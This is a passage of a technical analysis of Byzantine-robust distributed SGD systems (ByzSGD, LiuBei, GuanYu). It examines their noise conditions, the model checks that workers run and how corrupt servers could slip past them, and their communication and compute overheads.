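Like GuanYu's proof, the theorem assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution. An example shows what can go wrong when they don't.

Suppose ten clinics train a model together, seven treating adults and three treating children. The system is set up to tolerate three Byzantine clinics, but all ten are honest. A server waits for seven gradients, at least four of which come from clinics for adults, and uses MDA to average the four that are closest together. If the two groups' gradients differ enough, MDA will choose four clinics for adults at every step, and the model will learn nothing from the children's data. Larger batches don't help, because they reduce the noise but not the differences between clinics.

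El-Mhamdi and colleagues list data that differ between machines as an open question, together with the best frequency for the gather step.

### How much noise MDA tolerates

According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, MDA's guarantee holds only if the typical distance of an honest worker's gradient from the true gradient is less than (n − f)/2f times the length of the true gradient. This condition is reasonable in principle, because if the honest gradients look random, a group of hostile ones that are close to each other can dominate the result.

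The constant in the condition differs between papers. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses √8·f instead of 2f, which makes the limit about 30 per cent lower. The extra factor of √2 is plausible, because two independent noisy gradients are √2 times as far from each other as from the true gradient. An asynchronous server receives only q_w gradients, so its condition should use q_w in place of n. The table gives the limits on the ratio of noise to gradient.

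| Workers | Byzantine | Gradients received | Limit with 2f | Limit with √8·f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 18 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 18 | 5 | 18 | 1.3 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 5 | 13 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the first 100 steps of training and found that batches of 256 images were too small for five Byzantine workers out of 18, as described in the GuanYu section, but batches of 32 were enough for one. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so these two results imply a ratio between 1.3 and about 3 at 256 images. Satisfying the condition for five Byzantine workers might then take a batch of up to 1,400 images, if all gradients arrive. Krum's limit of 0.08 would require a batch about 260 times as large as MDA's limit of 1.3.

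The first 100 steps are the easiest part of the test because gradients are long early in training and get shorter as the model approaches a flat point of the loss, while the noise usually remains. The condition must hold at every possible model, so at a flat point, where the true gradient is zero, the noise must be zero too. That can happen if the model fits every training example perfectly, because every mini-batch then has a gradient of zero. Otherwise, the noise condition conflicts with convergence, just as the lower limit on the gradient does.

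### Hiding in the noise

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack from *A Little Is Enough* using the largest shift that the attack allows. The effect was small when 2 of 18, 3 of 21 or 4 of 20 workers were Byzantine. The fall in accuracy from 67% to around 40% mentioned in the GuanYu section occurred only with 8 Byzantine workers out of 20.

A rough calculation shows why the damage grows so quickly. As in the calculation for GuanYu, let s be the typical distance of an honest gradient from the true one, so that two honest gradients are about √2·s apart. Suppose all f Byzantine workers send the same vector, just under s from the true gradient. Each copy is then slightly closer to every honest gradient than the honest gradients are to each other. MDA will probably select all f copies, because they are at distance zero from one another, and fill the rest of the subset with n − 2f honest gradients.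 The average of the subset then moves away from the true gradient by f/(n − f) times s.

| Byzantine workers | Shift of the average, as a share of s |
|---|---|
| 2 of 18 | 0.13 |
| 3 of 21 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.67 |

If s is 1.3 times the length of the true gradient, eight attackers can cancel 87 per cent of the update, and if s is more than 1.5 times that length, they can reverse the update. With the noise exactly at El-Mhamdi and colleagues' limit, the attackers can cancel half of the update, whatever n and f are. Their condition is not overly cautious, because this kind of attack reverses training once the noise exceeds twice the limit.

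The run with eight Byzantine workers must have used the synchronous variant, since asynchronous ByzSGD tolerates at most six out of 20. El Mhamdi and colleagues had already reported the same result for LiuBei, which is also synchronous. An asynchronous server would do worse even with fewer attackers. With six Byzantine workers, it waits for 14 gradients and averages eight of them. Six of those eight may be Byzantine, so the shift could reach 0.75 times s.

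Larger batches made training more robust. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared batches of 100, 250, 500 and 2,000 images at the highest permitted share of Byzantine workers. Increasing the batch from 100 to 2,000 reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5. If 20 workers each use a batch of 2,000, they process 40,000 images per step, which is most of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

### Runs with different values of T

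El-Mhamdi and colleagues also trained with T set to 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 333. Without any attack, T made almost no difference to accuracy after a given number of updates. They explain that the models hardly drift apart when all the servers are honest. The workers' honesty matters even more, because Byzantine workers can push honest servers' models apart. In a synchronous network with honest workers, every server receives the same gradients, so the models don't drift apart and a gather step has nothing to correct.

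A second set of runs used a reversed attack, in which a Byzantine machine sends the correct vector multiplied by a negative number. Training converged for every value of T tested. It took longest with T = 1 but was also most stable. Gathering less often made accuracy fluctuate more towards the end, even when T was within the supposedly safe range.

The runs don't test the limit of 333, since none went beyond it. Runs with T = 1,000, or with no gather steps at all, would have shown whether the limit matters. The reversed attack is also the wrong one for testing the limit, because El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as an attack by a server, while the limit on T exists mainly because Byzantine workers can send different gradients to different servers. They report no such attack on ByzSGD, so the scatter phase remains untested against the attack that should cause the most drift.

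El Mhamdi and colleagues give a much more pessimistic estimate in the LiuBei paper. They argue that gathering every T steps can, in the worst case, increase the distance between honest servers' models by a factor of T, and that convergence may slow down accordingly. Neither paper's experiments showed anything close to a 333-fold slowdown, but neither paper tested the worst case.

### Using past gradients

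MDA looks only at the current step's gradients, so attackers can exploit small errors that build up over many steps. Honest workers' errors point in a different direction at each step and mostly cancel out, while Byzantine workers can push in the same direction every time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) that for any method that, like MDA, treats workers interchangeably and ignores their history, there are problems on which it ends up with an error proportional to the share of Byzantine workers and the variance of the noise. A smaller learning rate doesn't remove this error.

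The remedy they propose is worker momentum, the running average that the first section mentioned. In place of gₜ, each worker sends

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

where β is a number just below 1. If the errors at different steps are independent, this divides their variance by (1 + β)/(1 − β). With β = 0.9 the variance is 19 times smaller and the noise 4.4 times smaller, as if the worker had used a batch 19 times as large, but the worker doesn't have to process any more data. With β = 0.99 the noise is 14 times smaller.

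For ByzSGD with batches of 256 images, setting β = 0.9 would reduce the ratio of noise to gradient from 1.3–3 to 0.3–0.7. That satisfies El-Mhamdi and colleagues' condition for 5 of 18 workers in a synchronous network, and for 8 of 20. It should also slow the drift between servers, because MDA's outputs on two servers can differ by at most three times the diameter of the set of vectors the honest workers send.

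A drawback of momentum is that its running average includes gradients from earlier models. The average age of the gradients is about nine steps with β = 0.9 and 99 steps with β = 0.99. This matters little if the model changes slowly, so β can move closer to 1 as the learning rate falls. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, which Guerraoui co-wrote, combines momentum with rules such as MDA and needs no condition on the ratio of noise to gradient, but it assumes an honest server. Momentum also doesn't help the clinics with different patients, because the differences between their gradients persist from step to step.

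## How a worker tests a model pulled from a single server

In asynchronous ByzSGD, a worker downloads models from several servers at every step and takes their median. LiuBei, which the EPFL group published in November 2019, replaces most of these downloads with a check. The worker downloads one model, compares it with the model it expected based on its own gradient, and turns to another server if the downloaded model looks wrong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reused the check in the synchronous variant of ByzSGD. The check stopped every attack they tried, but it permits large deviations, and mini-batch noise can hide much of what it should detect.

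### The worker's loop

The servers run nearly the same loop as in asynchronous ByzSGD, but each one waits for the gradients of all the workers. Each worker draws a random number that determines which server it asks first. Then, in each step t:

1. The worker sends its gradient gₜ to all the servers, which combine the gradients with MDA and update their models.
2. Meanwhile, the worker predicts the next model from its own gradient alone: θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ, where θₜ is the model it used last.
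3. It pulls the updated model from one server. At each step it moves on to the next server in a fixed rotation.
4. It computes a new gradient gₜ₊₁ at the pulled model.
5. It runs two tests, the Lipschitz test and the distance test. If the model passes both, the worker keeps the model and the gradient. Otherwise it discards them and returns to step 3 with the next server.

At a gather step, every T steps, the worker skips the tests, downloads the models of all the servers and combines them.

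The check relies on a synchronous network. An honest server that receives gradients from every worker before the deadline has the testing worker's gradient among its inputs, so its new model should be close to that worker's prediction. In an asynchronous network, an honest server may have updated its model without that gradient.

El Mhamdi and colleagues say that a worker pulls at most f_s + 1 models per step, because any f_s + 1 consecutive servers in the rotation include at least one honest server. But this limit holds only if the worker never rejects an honest model by mistake. The pseudocode sets no maximum number of attempts, so a worker that rejects every server's model starts the rotation again.

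### The Lipschitz test

The worker estimates the Lipschitz constant l, the limit on how fast the gradient can change, as

k = ‖gₜ₊₁ − gₜ‖ / ‖θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖

and accepts the model only if k is no larger than the (n_s − f_s)/n_s quantile of all the ratios it has calculated so far. With four servers, one of them Byzantine, three quarters of the earlier ratios lie at or below this threshold. The EPFL group had already used similar ratios to reject gradients from Byzantine workers in asynchronous training.

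The worker computes k by dividing the change in its gradient by the change it predicted in the model, not by the change the server sent. This exposes a server that moves the model much further than one step should. Suppose the loss is again (θ − 3)²/2, with θ = 0, a learning rate of 0.001 and no noise. The worker's gradient is −3, so it predicts a model of 0.003. If an honest server sends 0.003, the gradient there is −2.997, so k is 0.003/0.003 = 1, which equals l. If a corrupt server sends 1, the gradient is −2 and k is 1/0.003, or about 333. If the worker divided by the actual change instead, it would get 1/1 = 1 and accept the corrupt model.

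Noise spoils this. The predicted change is just ηₜgₜ, so

k = ‖gₜ₊₁ − gₜ‖ / (ηₜ‖gₜ‖)

and the two gradients come from different mini-batches. Suppose again that the typical error of a worker's gradient is 1.3 times the length of the true gradient. Two gradients at the very same model are then about √2 × 1.3 = 1.84 true lengths apart, and a single noisy gradient is about √(1 + 1.3²) = 1.64 true lengths long. The ratio k comes out at about 1.12/η. With a learning rate of 0.001 that is 1,120, even if l is 1 and the model has not moved at all. The worker is mostly measuring noise.

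The convergence theorem requires a falling learning rate, which worsens the problem. With ηₜ = 1/t, the ratio for an honest model would be about 1.12t at step t, but the threshold, which is the three-quarters quantile of the earlier ratios, would be only about 0.84t. The worker would reject nearly every honest model and keep asking for another. Comparing ‖gₜ₊₁ − gₜ‖/‖gₜ‖ across steps, without the learning rate, would avoid this.

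### The distance test

El Mhamdi and colleagues call the other test the models filter, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it the Outliers filter. The worker accepts the pulled model only if its distance from the prediction is less than

η‖g‖ · [ (3T + 2)(n_w − f_w)/(4f_w) + 2((t − 1) mod T) ]

The factor η‖g‖ is the length of one ordinary step by the worker, so the expression in square brackets says how many such steps the pulled model may be from the prediction. It has three sources:

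- Honest servers drift apart during a scatter phase. El Mhamdi and colleagues put the largest gap at ¾ · T(n_w − f_w)/f_w steps.
- The server moves along MDA's output and the worker's prediction along the worker's own gradient. These differ by at most (n_w − f_w)/(2f_w) times the length of the worker's gradient, which together with the drift gives the first term in the brackets.
- Each step since the last gather step adds an allowance of 2.

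The learning rate and gradient in the formula are indexed by T·(t mod T). With T = 333, a worker at step 400 would need its gradient from step 22,311, which it has not reached yet. The formula makes sense if the index stands for the last gather step, which is step 333 in this example.

For the group's setup of 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and T = 333, the first term is 1,001 × 12/32, or about 375. The total is about 1,040 just before the next gather step. The table compares this with setups with fewer Byzantine workers.

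| Byzantine workers, of 20 | Steps permitted after a gather step | Steps permitted before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 375 | about 1,040 |
| 4 | about 1,000 | about 1,660 |
| 1 | about 4,750 | about 5,420 |

The test becomes looser as the operator expects fewer Byzantine workers, even though fewer of them can cause less drift. This happens because the derivation uses MDA's noise limit in place of the actual noise, and that limit is higher when fewer workers are Byzantine. With f_w = 0, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit.

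### Why a worker needs both tests

With the Lipschitz test alone, a corrupt server could send a model arbitrarily far from the honest ones, as long as the gradient there looked ordinary. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the worst attack on this test as a model that passes it but yields hardly any gradient, which drastically slows training. Suppose the server sends a model from a flat region of the loss, where the gradient is zero for every training example. The worker then computes k = ‖0 − gₜ‖/(ηₜ‖gₜ‖) = 1/η. This is lower than the 1.12/η of an honest model in the noisy example, so the corrupt model passes more easily, and the worker sends the servers a gradient of zero.

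This attack is also why they require n_s > 3f_s. They calculate that a worker accepts n_s − f_s of every n_s models on average. If f_s of the accepted models are corrupt, the other n_s − 2f_s are honest, which is a majority of those accepted only when n_s > 3f_s. With four servers, one of them corrupt, the worker would accept three of every four models, at least two of them honest.

The distance test rules out faraway models but ignores direction. A corrupt server can send a model that is close enough to pass but lies on the wrong side of the honest one, where the loss is higher or the gradient misleading. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that the Lipschitz test catches such a model. It does in the example without noise, where a model only 1 away from the prediction raised k from 1 to 333.

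### What fits inside the permitted gap

A server that knows the formula can aim for the edge of the permitted gap, and the easiest way to use the gap is to send an old model. A scatter phase lasts 333 steps, and the worker accepts models up to a distance of at least 375 steps from its prediction. If all steps were about as long as η‖g‖, a corrupt server could keep sending the model from the last gather step, or even the one before, and pass the distance test every time. Towards the end of a phase, it could send a model more than 1,000 steps old, in experiments that ran for about 1,400 steps.

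A corrupt server can do more damage by choosing the model deliberately. In the example with θ = 0 and a gradient of −3, the permitted gap right after a gather step is 375 × 0.003, or about 1.1. The server sends 1.1, where the gradient is −1.9, so the worker pushes the model up by about a third less than it should. By the end of the phase, the honest models have reached about 0.85 and the gap has grown to 3.1. The server can now send 3.9, past the minimum at 3. There the gradient is 0.9, and the worker pushes the model down instead of up.

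The same figures follow from the rule for T, whatever the shape of the loss. T is at most 1/(3ηl), so if an operator uses the largest safe value, a model D steps from the prediction changes the true gradient by at most D/(3T) times ‖g‖. This bound is 0.375‖g‖ right after a gather step and 1.04‖g‖ just before the next one.

In the noisy example, two honest gradients differ by 1.12‖g‖. The noise and the change caused by the corrupt model point in unrelated directions, so the squares of their lengths add, and a corrupt model at the edge of the gap raises the ratio k by only 5 per cent at the start of a phase. By the end of the phase, such a model can raise k by 36 per cent. If honest ratios vary by more than 5 per cent from step to step, the Lipschitz test will rarely reject a corrupt model that passes the distance test early in a phase.

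A worker could reduce the noise by computing both gradients on the same mini-batch, since most of the difference would then come from the model. That requires one more gradient per step, which doubles the worker's computation.

If the worker accepts a corrupt model, its next prediction starts from that model, so the honest models look far away. If the honest servers have drifted apart, some of their models may exceed the permitted gap, and the worker rejects them. If two of seven servers are Byzantine and next to each other in the rotation, they could each use the full gap in successive steps and lead the worker about 750 steps away.

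### How many workers one server can mislead

The tests in LiuBei leave some workers entirely dependent on a corrupt server for a step, whereas a median limits that server's influence on every worker. With four servers, one of them corrupt, a quarter of the workers pull from the corrupt server first at any given step. If 8 of 20 workers are Byzantine, that includes three of the 12 honest workers on average. If the corrupt model passes the tests, each honest server receives eight hostile gradients and three that honest workers computed at the wrong model. That makes 11 bad gradients out of 20, while the system can tolerate only eight.

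These three gradients are less harmful than hostile ones, because the distance test limits how far the models used to compute them can be from the honest models. But they can still help the Byzantine workers, because MDA looks for the tightest group of twelve gradients, and an adversary that controls both the server and the Byzantine workers can place the hostile gradients near the misled ones.

El Mhamdi and colleagues rely on the random starting points and the rotation to give most workers useful models. But each worker draws its starting point only once, so if six honest workers share the same one, the corrupt server can mislead all six every fourth step for the whole run. An operator can allow for this by setting f_w higher than the expected number of Byzantine workers. With four servers and 20 workers, f_w = 8 covers four Byzantine workers and the four honest workers that, on average,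 pull from the corrupt server at each step.

### Four attacks by a corrupt server

The group tested the check with four servers, one of them Byzantine. That is one server too few for ByzSGD, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues still count one Byzantine server in four in their measurements. The corrupt server used one of four attacks:

- *Reversed*: it multiplied the correct model by a negative number.
- *Partial drop*: it set a random 10 per cent of the weights to zero, which also imitates a network that loses packets.
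- *Random*: it replaced the weights with random numbers.
- *LIE*, named after *A Little Is Enough*: it multiplied every weight by 1.035.

Training reached the same accuracy in every case as it did without an attack. El Mhamdi and colleagues report that some corrupt models passed one of the two tests, but none passed both.

The result shows that the tests stop blatant corruption, but it is little evidence of how they handle a server that works around them. Reversing a model moves it by more than its own length, and zeroing a tenth of the weights moves it by about a third of its length. Only the LIE attack is subtle. It multiplies every weight by 1.035, which moves the model by 3.5 per cent of its length, and it may do little harm even when it gets past the tests. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) without bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales all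 the outputs equally, so the network still picks the same class for every image. In such a network with five layers, the attack increases the outputs by 19 per cent.

None of the four attacks depends on the thresholds. An old model or one at the edge of the permitted gap would have been a harder test, especially if Byzantine workers were also pushing the honest servers apart.

### Rejected models and wasted work

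El-Mhamdi and colleagues also counted how often workers rejected honest models during the first 500 steps. Without an attack, workers rejected at most 1 per cent of the models, and this rate hardly changed with T. At T = 1 it was zero because every step was a gather step, so the workers never ran the tests.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the definition of the Lipschitz test. If the ratio varies randomly around a steady value, a quarter of honest ratios should exceed the three-quarters quantile of the earlier ones. The group's own estimate, that a worker accepts n_s − f_s of every n_s models, implies the same rejection rate. The group concludes that a worker needs n_s + f_s pulls in n_s steps, or five pulls in four steps. A rejection rate of 1 per cent would require the ratios to fall for most of the run, or the program to differ from its description. The rejection rate is therefore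 worth measuring first in any reimplementation.

Under the reversed attack, the waste rose to as much as 25 per cent, especially when T was 50 or more. Under the other attacks, false rejections stayed below 3.5 per cent. El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the 25 per cent limit to the share of corrupt servers. That share fits the downloads a worker wastes on the corrupt server's own models. But they set out to count rejected honest models, which the share doesn't limit, and the two kinds of waste can add up.

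Each rejected model also wastes a gradient computation, because the worker has to compute a gradient at the pulled model before it can run the Lipschitz test. If the model passes, the worker uses that gradient anyway, so the test adds almost no computation. If the model fails, the worker discards the gradient and computes another at the next server's model. The distance test needs no new gradient, so a worker that ran it first could reject the crudest fakes after only downloading them. The published pseudocode always computes the gradient first.

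Because the servers wait for every worker, a delay for one worker delays everyone. With 20 honest workers and four servers, the chance that no worker starts with the corrupt server in a given step is (3/4)²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. If that server always sends rubbish, at least one worker has to download a second model and compute a second gradient in nearly every step. This increases the number of downloads by only about a quarter, but it can nearly double the time the workers' part of a step takes.

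### The gather step and the proof

At a gather step, LiuBei's servers use a rule called mean around median (MeaMed), which finds the median of each entry and averages the n − f values closest to it. Unlike the median, MeaMed can take an honest server outside the range of the honest models. Suppose three honest servers hold 0, 0 and 10, and the corrupt server sends −9. The median is 0, the three values closest to it are 0, 0 and −9, and their average is −3. So the argument that ranges never widen, which the contraction proof for ByzSGD depends on, doesn't work for LiuBei.

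ByzSGD's servers switched to the median. For the workers in the synchronous variant, El-Mhamdi and colleagues specify the median in the text but MeaMed in the pseudocode, and the median is the safer choice.

The convergence proof for the synchronous variant is circular because it assumes that gradients vanish in order to prove that they do. The distance bound limits the gap between honest models to a multiple of ‖g‖, the length of a worker's gradient. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that ‖g‖ tends to zero, so the gap does too, and use this to prove that the gradient of the loss tends to zero. But a mini-batch gradient usually stays noisy even where the true gradient is zero. The ByzSGD paper repeats the argument and attributes the vanishing gradient to "the guarantees given by SGD", which hold for ordinary training with an honest server.

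### Ranking models, testing them on data and checking the computation

A few months before LiuBei, *Distributed Byzantine Tolerant Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Era of Big Data* (2019) used a worker's own model as the reference in a system without servers. Each of N workers receives the models of all the others and, if at most p workers are Byzantine, keeps the N − p − 1 models closest to its own. Ranking models by distance requires no estimate of l, no learning rate and no formula for the permitted gap, and a worker always has models to accept. But each worker needs every peer's model at every step, which LiuBei avoids, and a worker whose model has drifted away from the others compares their models with a poor reference.

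Neither of LiuBei's tests uses the loss, the most direct sign of a bad model. A worker already computes the loss on its mini-batch when it computes the gradient, so checking it would take almost no extra computation. For a fairer comparison, the worker could also compute its predicted model's loss on the same examples, without computing another gradient. It would then detect a server that sends a model with a higher loss than an honest server's, even if that model were close to the prediction.

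A loss test can also accept bad models and reject good ones. The adversary in these papers can read all the training data, so it could look for a nearby model that fits the workers' examples unusually well. Such a model has a low loss and hardly any gradient, so it passes the test while the worker contributes almost nothing to training. A model with a backdoor performs normally on ordinary examples and fails only on inputs that contain a secret pattern, which the worker's own data would not include. When workers hold different data, a model that is better on average can be worse for one of them. LiuBei's tests are less sensitive to this problem because each worker compares its gradients only with its own earlier ones.

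All of these checks test whether a model is plausible, so an attacker can still send a wrong model that passes. *PRoVeFL* (2026) instead aims to verify the servers' aggregation. It covers federated learning with two or more servers, at least one of them honest, where any number of clients may also be malicious. The corrupt servers may drop or alter updates, or send clients an incorrect global model. If a corrupt server ignores updates, the protocol may produce no model, but it must detect the misbehaviour. In LiuBei, by contrast, a worker can move to the next server and keep training, at the risk of accepting a wrong model that is close enough to pass the checks.

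## What the extra servers cost in messages and time

Replicating the server multiplies the traffic of every training step, because each worker sends its gradient to several machines instead of one. With five servers, asynchronous ByzSGD sends five times as much data as ordinary training. Several servers can send and receive at once, so a step does not necessarily take five times as long. The EPFL group measured the slowdown only on image classifiers in a research cluster, so the slowdown for larger models or slower networks has to be estimated by counting messages.

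### Counting vectors

A model and a gradient each have d entries, one per parameter, so the number of vectors sent in a step is a good measure of its traffic. Requests and step numbers add almost nothing. With n_w workers and n_s servers, an ordinary step takes:

- 2n_w vectors with one trusted server, which sends each worker a model and gets a gradient back
- 2n_w·n_s + n_s(n_s − 1) with GuanYu, whose servers also exchange models at every step
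- 2n_w·n_s with asynchronous ByzSGD
- n_w·n_s + n_w with LiuBei, whose workers each download one model but still send their gradients to every server

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give ByzSGD's traffic as on the order of d·n_w·n_s when the servers rarely exchange models, and d·n_s(n_w + n_s) when they exchange them often. The second formula also fits GuanYu. LiuBei downloads fewer models, but this removes only about half of the vectors, so its traffic also grows like d·n_w·n_s.

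El-Mhamdi and colleagues also stress that ByzSGD adds no communication rounds to an ordinary step. Each extra round would add a network delay and a wait for the slowest machine in the quorum, which ByzSGD avoids in all but one of every T steps. Skipping the extra round saves little data, because training usually involves far more workers than servers and most vectors travel between the two groups.

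### One step with ResNet-50

ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, takes up 89.8 MB. Suppose 20 workers train it and the system must tolerate one Byzantine server. The table gives the traffic of an ordinary step when each design uses as few servers as it can. The last two columns each give the total number of vectors one machine sends and receives over the network.

| Design | Servers | Vectors per step | Total | Per server | Per worker |
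|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted server | 1 | 40 | 3.6 GB | 40 | 2 |
| GuanYu | 6 | 270 | 24.2 GB | 50 | 12 |
| Asynchronous ByzSGD | 5 | 200 | 18.0 GB | 40 | 10 |
| Synchronous ByzSGD | 5 | 120 | 10.8 GB | 24 | 6 |
| LiuBei | 4 | 100 | 9.0 GB | 25 | 5 |

The server figures for LiuBei and synchronous ByzSGD are averages for the case where no worker rejects a model. A committee of four servers that keeps exact copies would also send 100 large vectors per step when nothing goes wrong, plus small messages for its rounds of voting.

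Tolerating a second Byzantine server takes three more servers in every design. In asynchronous ByzSGD, they add 120 vectors (10.8 GB) to each step, which is three times the total traffic of training with one trusted server.

A gather step in asynchronous ByzSGD adds 20 vectors, because each of the five servers sends its model to the other four. This raises the total from 18.0 to 19.8 GB. LiuBei's gather step adds proportionally more traffic, because the servers exchange 12 models and every worker downloads four models instead of one. The step transfers 172 vectors, or 15.4 GB.

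These additions soon become negligible when spread over T steps. Asynchronous ByzSGD sends an average of 200 + 20/T vectors per step, so gathering every ten steps adds 1 per cent to the traffic compared with never gathering. LiuBei averages 100 + 72/T, so gathering every ten steps adds 7 per cent. The EPFL group found that runs with a larger T finished sooner when nobody attacked, but by this count T = 10 already gives most of the saving, and letting the servers drift for 333 steps adds very little.

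### Which connection fills up first

The total traffic matters most when all the messages share one connection or when somebody pays by the gigabyte. In a data centre, each machine usually has its own cable to a switch, and the busiest cable limits the speed. With one trusted server, the busiest cable is the server's, which carries 40 vectors per step. In asynchronous ByzSGD, each server's cable also carries 40, so if the switch can keep up, the transfers may take no longer than with a single server, even though the total traffic is five times as large. In LiuBei, each server's cable carries only 25 because the servers share the downloads.

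The last column of the table matters more for workers with slow connections. Suppose each worker is a hospital that can send and receive 100 megabits per second, and that the servers have fast connections. One ResNet-50 gradient takes 7.2 seconds to send. If a hospital makes its transfers one at a time, they take 14 seconds per step with one trusted server, 36 with LiuBei, 72 with asynchronous ByzSGD and 86 with GuanYu.

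### A model with billions of parameters

A model with 7 billion four-byte parameters takes up 28 GB. With 20 workers, one step moves 1.1 TB under one trusted server, 2.8 TB under LiuBei, 5.6 TB under asynchronous ByzSGD and 7.6 TB under GuanYu. Storing each number in two bytes would halve these figures.

The EPFL group's test machines had network connections of 20 gigabits per second. At that speed, one 28 GB vector takes about 11 seconds to send, and the 40 vectors that pass through a single trusted server take about seven and a half minutes if sent one after another. So at this size a single server is already a serious bottleneck, and replicating it multiplies a communication load that few operators would accept even with one server.

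MDA also needs a lot of memory. A machine can compute a coordinate-wise median piece by piece and discard each piece when it has finished, but MDA needs the distances between whole gradients before it can decide which ones to average. With 20 workers, up to six of them Byzantine, an asynchronous server waits for 14 gradients. Together these take up 392 GB, more than the 256 GiB of memory in each of the group's test machines.

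### Computation

MDA examines every subset of n − f gradients, but with 20 workers this search takes less computation than finding the distances between gradients. The server first computes the distance between each of the 190 pairs of gradients, which takes about 4.5 billion subtractions for ResNet-50. The search then needs only these stored distances. If 8 workers may be Byzantine, there are 125,970 subsets of 12 gradients, with 66 pairs in each, so the server looks up a distance about 8 million times.

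El-Mhamdi and colleagues put this computation on the order of C(n_w, f_w) + n_w²·d, where C(n_w, f_w) is the number of subsets and d is the size of the model. The second term is larger for a small group, but the first soon overtakes it as the group grows. With 40 workers, 16 of them possibly Byzantine, there are about 63 billion subsets, and a straightforward search at a billion look-ups per second would take almost five hours for every training step.

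Tests with few Byzantine workers don't show this growth. In *Garfield*, a paper about a software library for Byzantine-robust training, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) timed several rules on a GPU with vectors of 10 million entries. MDA's time grew only with the square of the number of inputs. But they assumed that fewer than a quarter of the inputs were hostile. With three hostile inputs out of 17, there are 680 subsets, whereas with eight there would be 24,310.

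Medians take much less computation, on the order of n_s·d operations. In asynchronous ByzSGD with five servers, a worker finds the median of four numbers for each parameter, and it can divide the parameters among its processor cores. In the GPU test, the median took only slightly longer than a plain average, which took about 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 vectors.

In LiuBei and synchronous ByzSGD, a worker must also compute an extra gradient each time it rejects a model, which can delay the whole step. On the CPU machines in the *Garfield* tests, computing a ResNet-50 gradient took about 1.6 seconds, so a corrupt server that always sends an obviously bad model could add roughly that much to nearly every step.

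### Timings against TensorFlow

The EPFL group reports overhead in two ways, as reduced throughput (model updates per second) and as the extra time a system needs to reach a given accuracy (convergence overhead). All the runs below used CPUs and had no attackers, so they show the overhead of protection when nothing goes wrong.

| System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GuanYu | its own build without robust rules | up to 33% more time |
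| LiuBei | TensorFlow | 24% convergence overhead |
| LiuBei | GuanYu | 70% higher throughput |
| ByzSGD, slowest variant | TensorFlow | 32% convergence overhead |
| Synchronous ByzSGD | TensorFlow | 24–176% throughput overhead |
| Asynchronous ByzSGD | TensorFlow | 28–220% throughput overhead |

GuanYu's 33 per cent is not comparable with the other figures because its baseline, the group's own non-robust build, was much slower than ordinary TensorFlow. Guerraoui and colleagues describe a likely reason. In TensorFlow's standard distributed mode, all machines share one graph of computations, and a Byzantine machine could use it to run code on honest machines. A robust system therefore gives each machine its own graph. It must then take every vector out of TensorFlow, pack it into a network message and unpack it at the other end. The group found that these conversions take noticeable time. A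 user who moves from TensorFlow to GuanYu is slowed by the conversions as well as by the robust rules.

ByzSGD's 32 per cent slowdown was measured under favourable conditions. The model, CifarNet, was only 6.7 MB, and each worker used batches of 250 images. TensorFlow reached 60 per cent accuracy in 268 seconds, so the slowest ByzSGD variant took about 354 seconds. Large batches make the workers compute for longer between messages, so communication takes up a smaller share of the total time. The gap was wider with batches of 100. The choice of 60 per cent accuracy also helps ByzSGD, because its final accuracy was around 5 per cent lower than TensorFlow's and it never reaches TensorFlow's highest accuracy levels.

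A throughput overhead of 220 per cent means that each update takes 3.2 times as long. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured throughput on models from 0.3 to 239.2 MB, and the synchronous variant was up to 70 per cent faster than the asynchronous one, with the largest gains on large models. If all these ranges cover the same models, then on the model with the 70 per cent gain, asynchronous ByzSGD takes at most 3.2 times as long as TensorFlow, and the synchronous variant at most 1.9 times as long. The synchronous variant's worst case of 2.76 would then have to come from a different model, probably a smaller one, where message size matters less and the time spent on fixed steps such as packing and waiting matters more.

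Updates per second also don't measure how much data goes into each update. With 20 workers, five of them possibly Byzantine, an asynchronous server waits for 15 gradients and MDA averages ten of them, while plain TensorFlow averages all 20. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that asynchronous ByzSGD trained faster when they declared more Byzantine machines, because each machine then waited for fewer replies. However, the updates were noisier and a larger share of the work was discarded.

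LiuBei's lead over GuanYu might be larger in a fair test, because El Mhamdi and colleagues ran GuanYu with one server too few. With 20 workers, GuanYu sends 220 vectors per step with five servers and 270 with six, while LiuBei sends 100. The measured gain of 70 per cent is smaller than either count implies, as expected if the servers' connections work in parallel.

In another ByzSGD experiment, El-Mhamdi and colleagues raised the declared number of Byzantine servers from zero to three and found that training took slightly longer as the number rose. All the runs had ten servers, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of adding servers. The run with three declared Byzantine servers also fell short of ByzSGD's own condition, which requires at least eleven servers in that case.

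### Corrupt workers, corrupt servers and no server

The Garfield library makes it possible to compare several kinds of protection in one piece of software. Guerraoui and colleagues ran four deployments:

- one trusted server with a robust rule, which tolerates Byzantine workers
- replicated servers, which also tolerate Byzantine servers and exchange models at every step, as in GuanYu
- a serverless deployment, in which every machine is both worker and server
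- a crash-tolerant deployment, in which several servers average the gradients and workers download the model from one of them, switching to another if it stops responding

The CPU runs used TensorFlow with 18 workers, six servers and the Bulyan aggregation rule. Bulyan selects gradients by repeatedly applying a rule such as Multi-Krum, then averages the values closest to the median in each position. The GPU runs used PyTorch with ten workers, three servers and Multi-Krum. The table gives the slowdown relative to the ordinary version of each framework, for models of various sizes.

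| Deployment | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server, robust rule | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Crash-tolerant servers | 83–537% | 7–286% |
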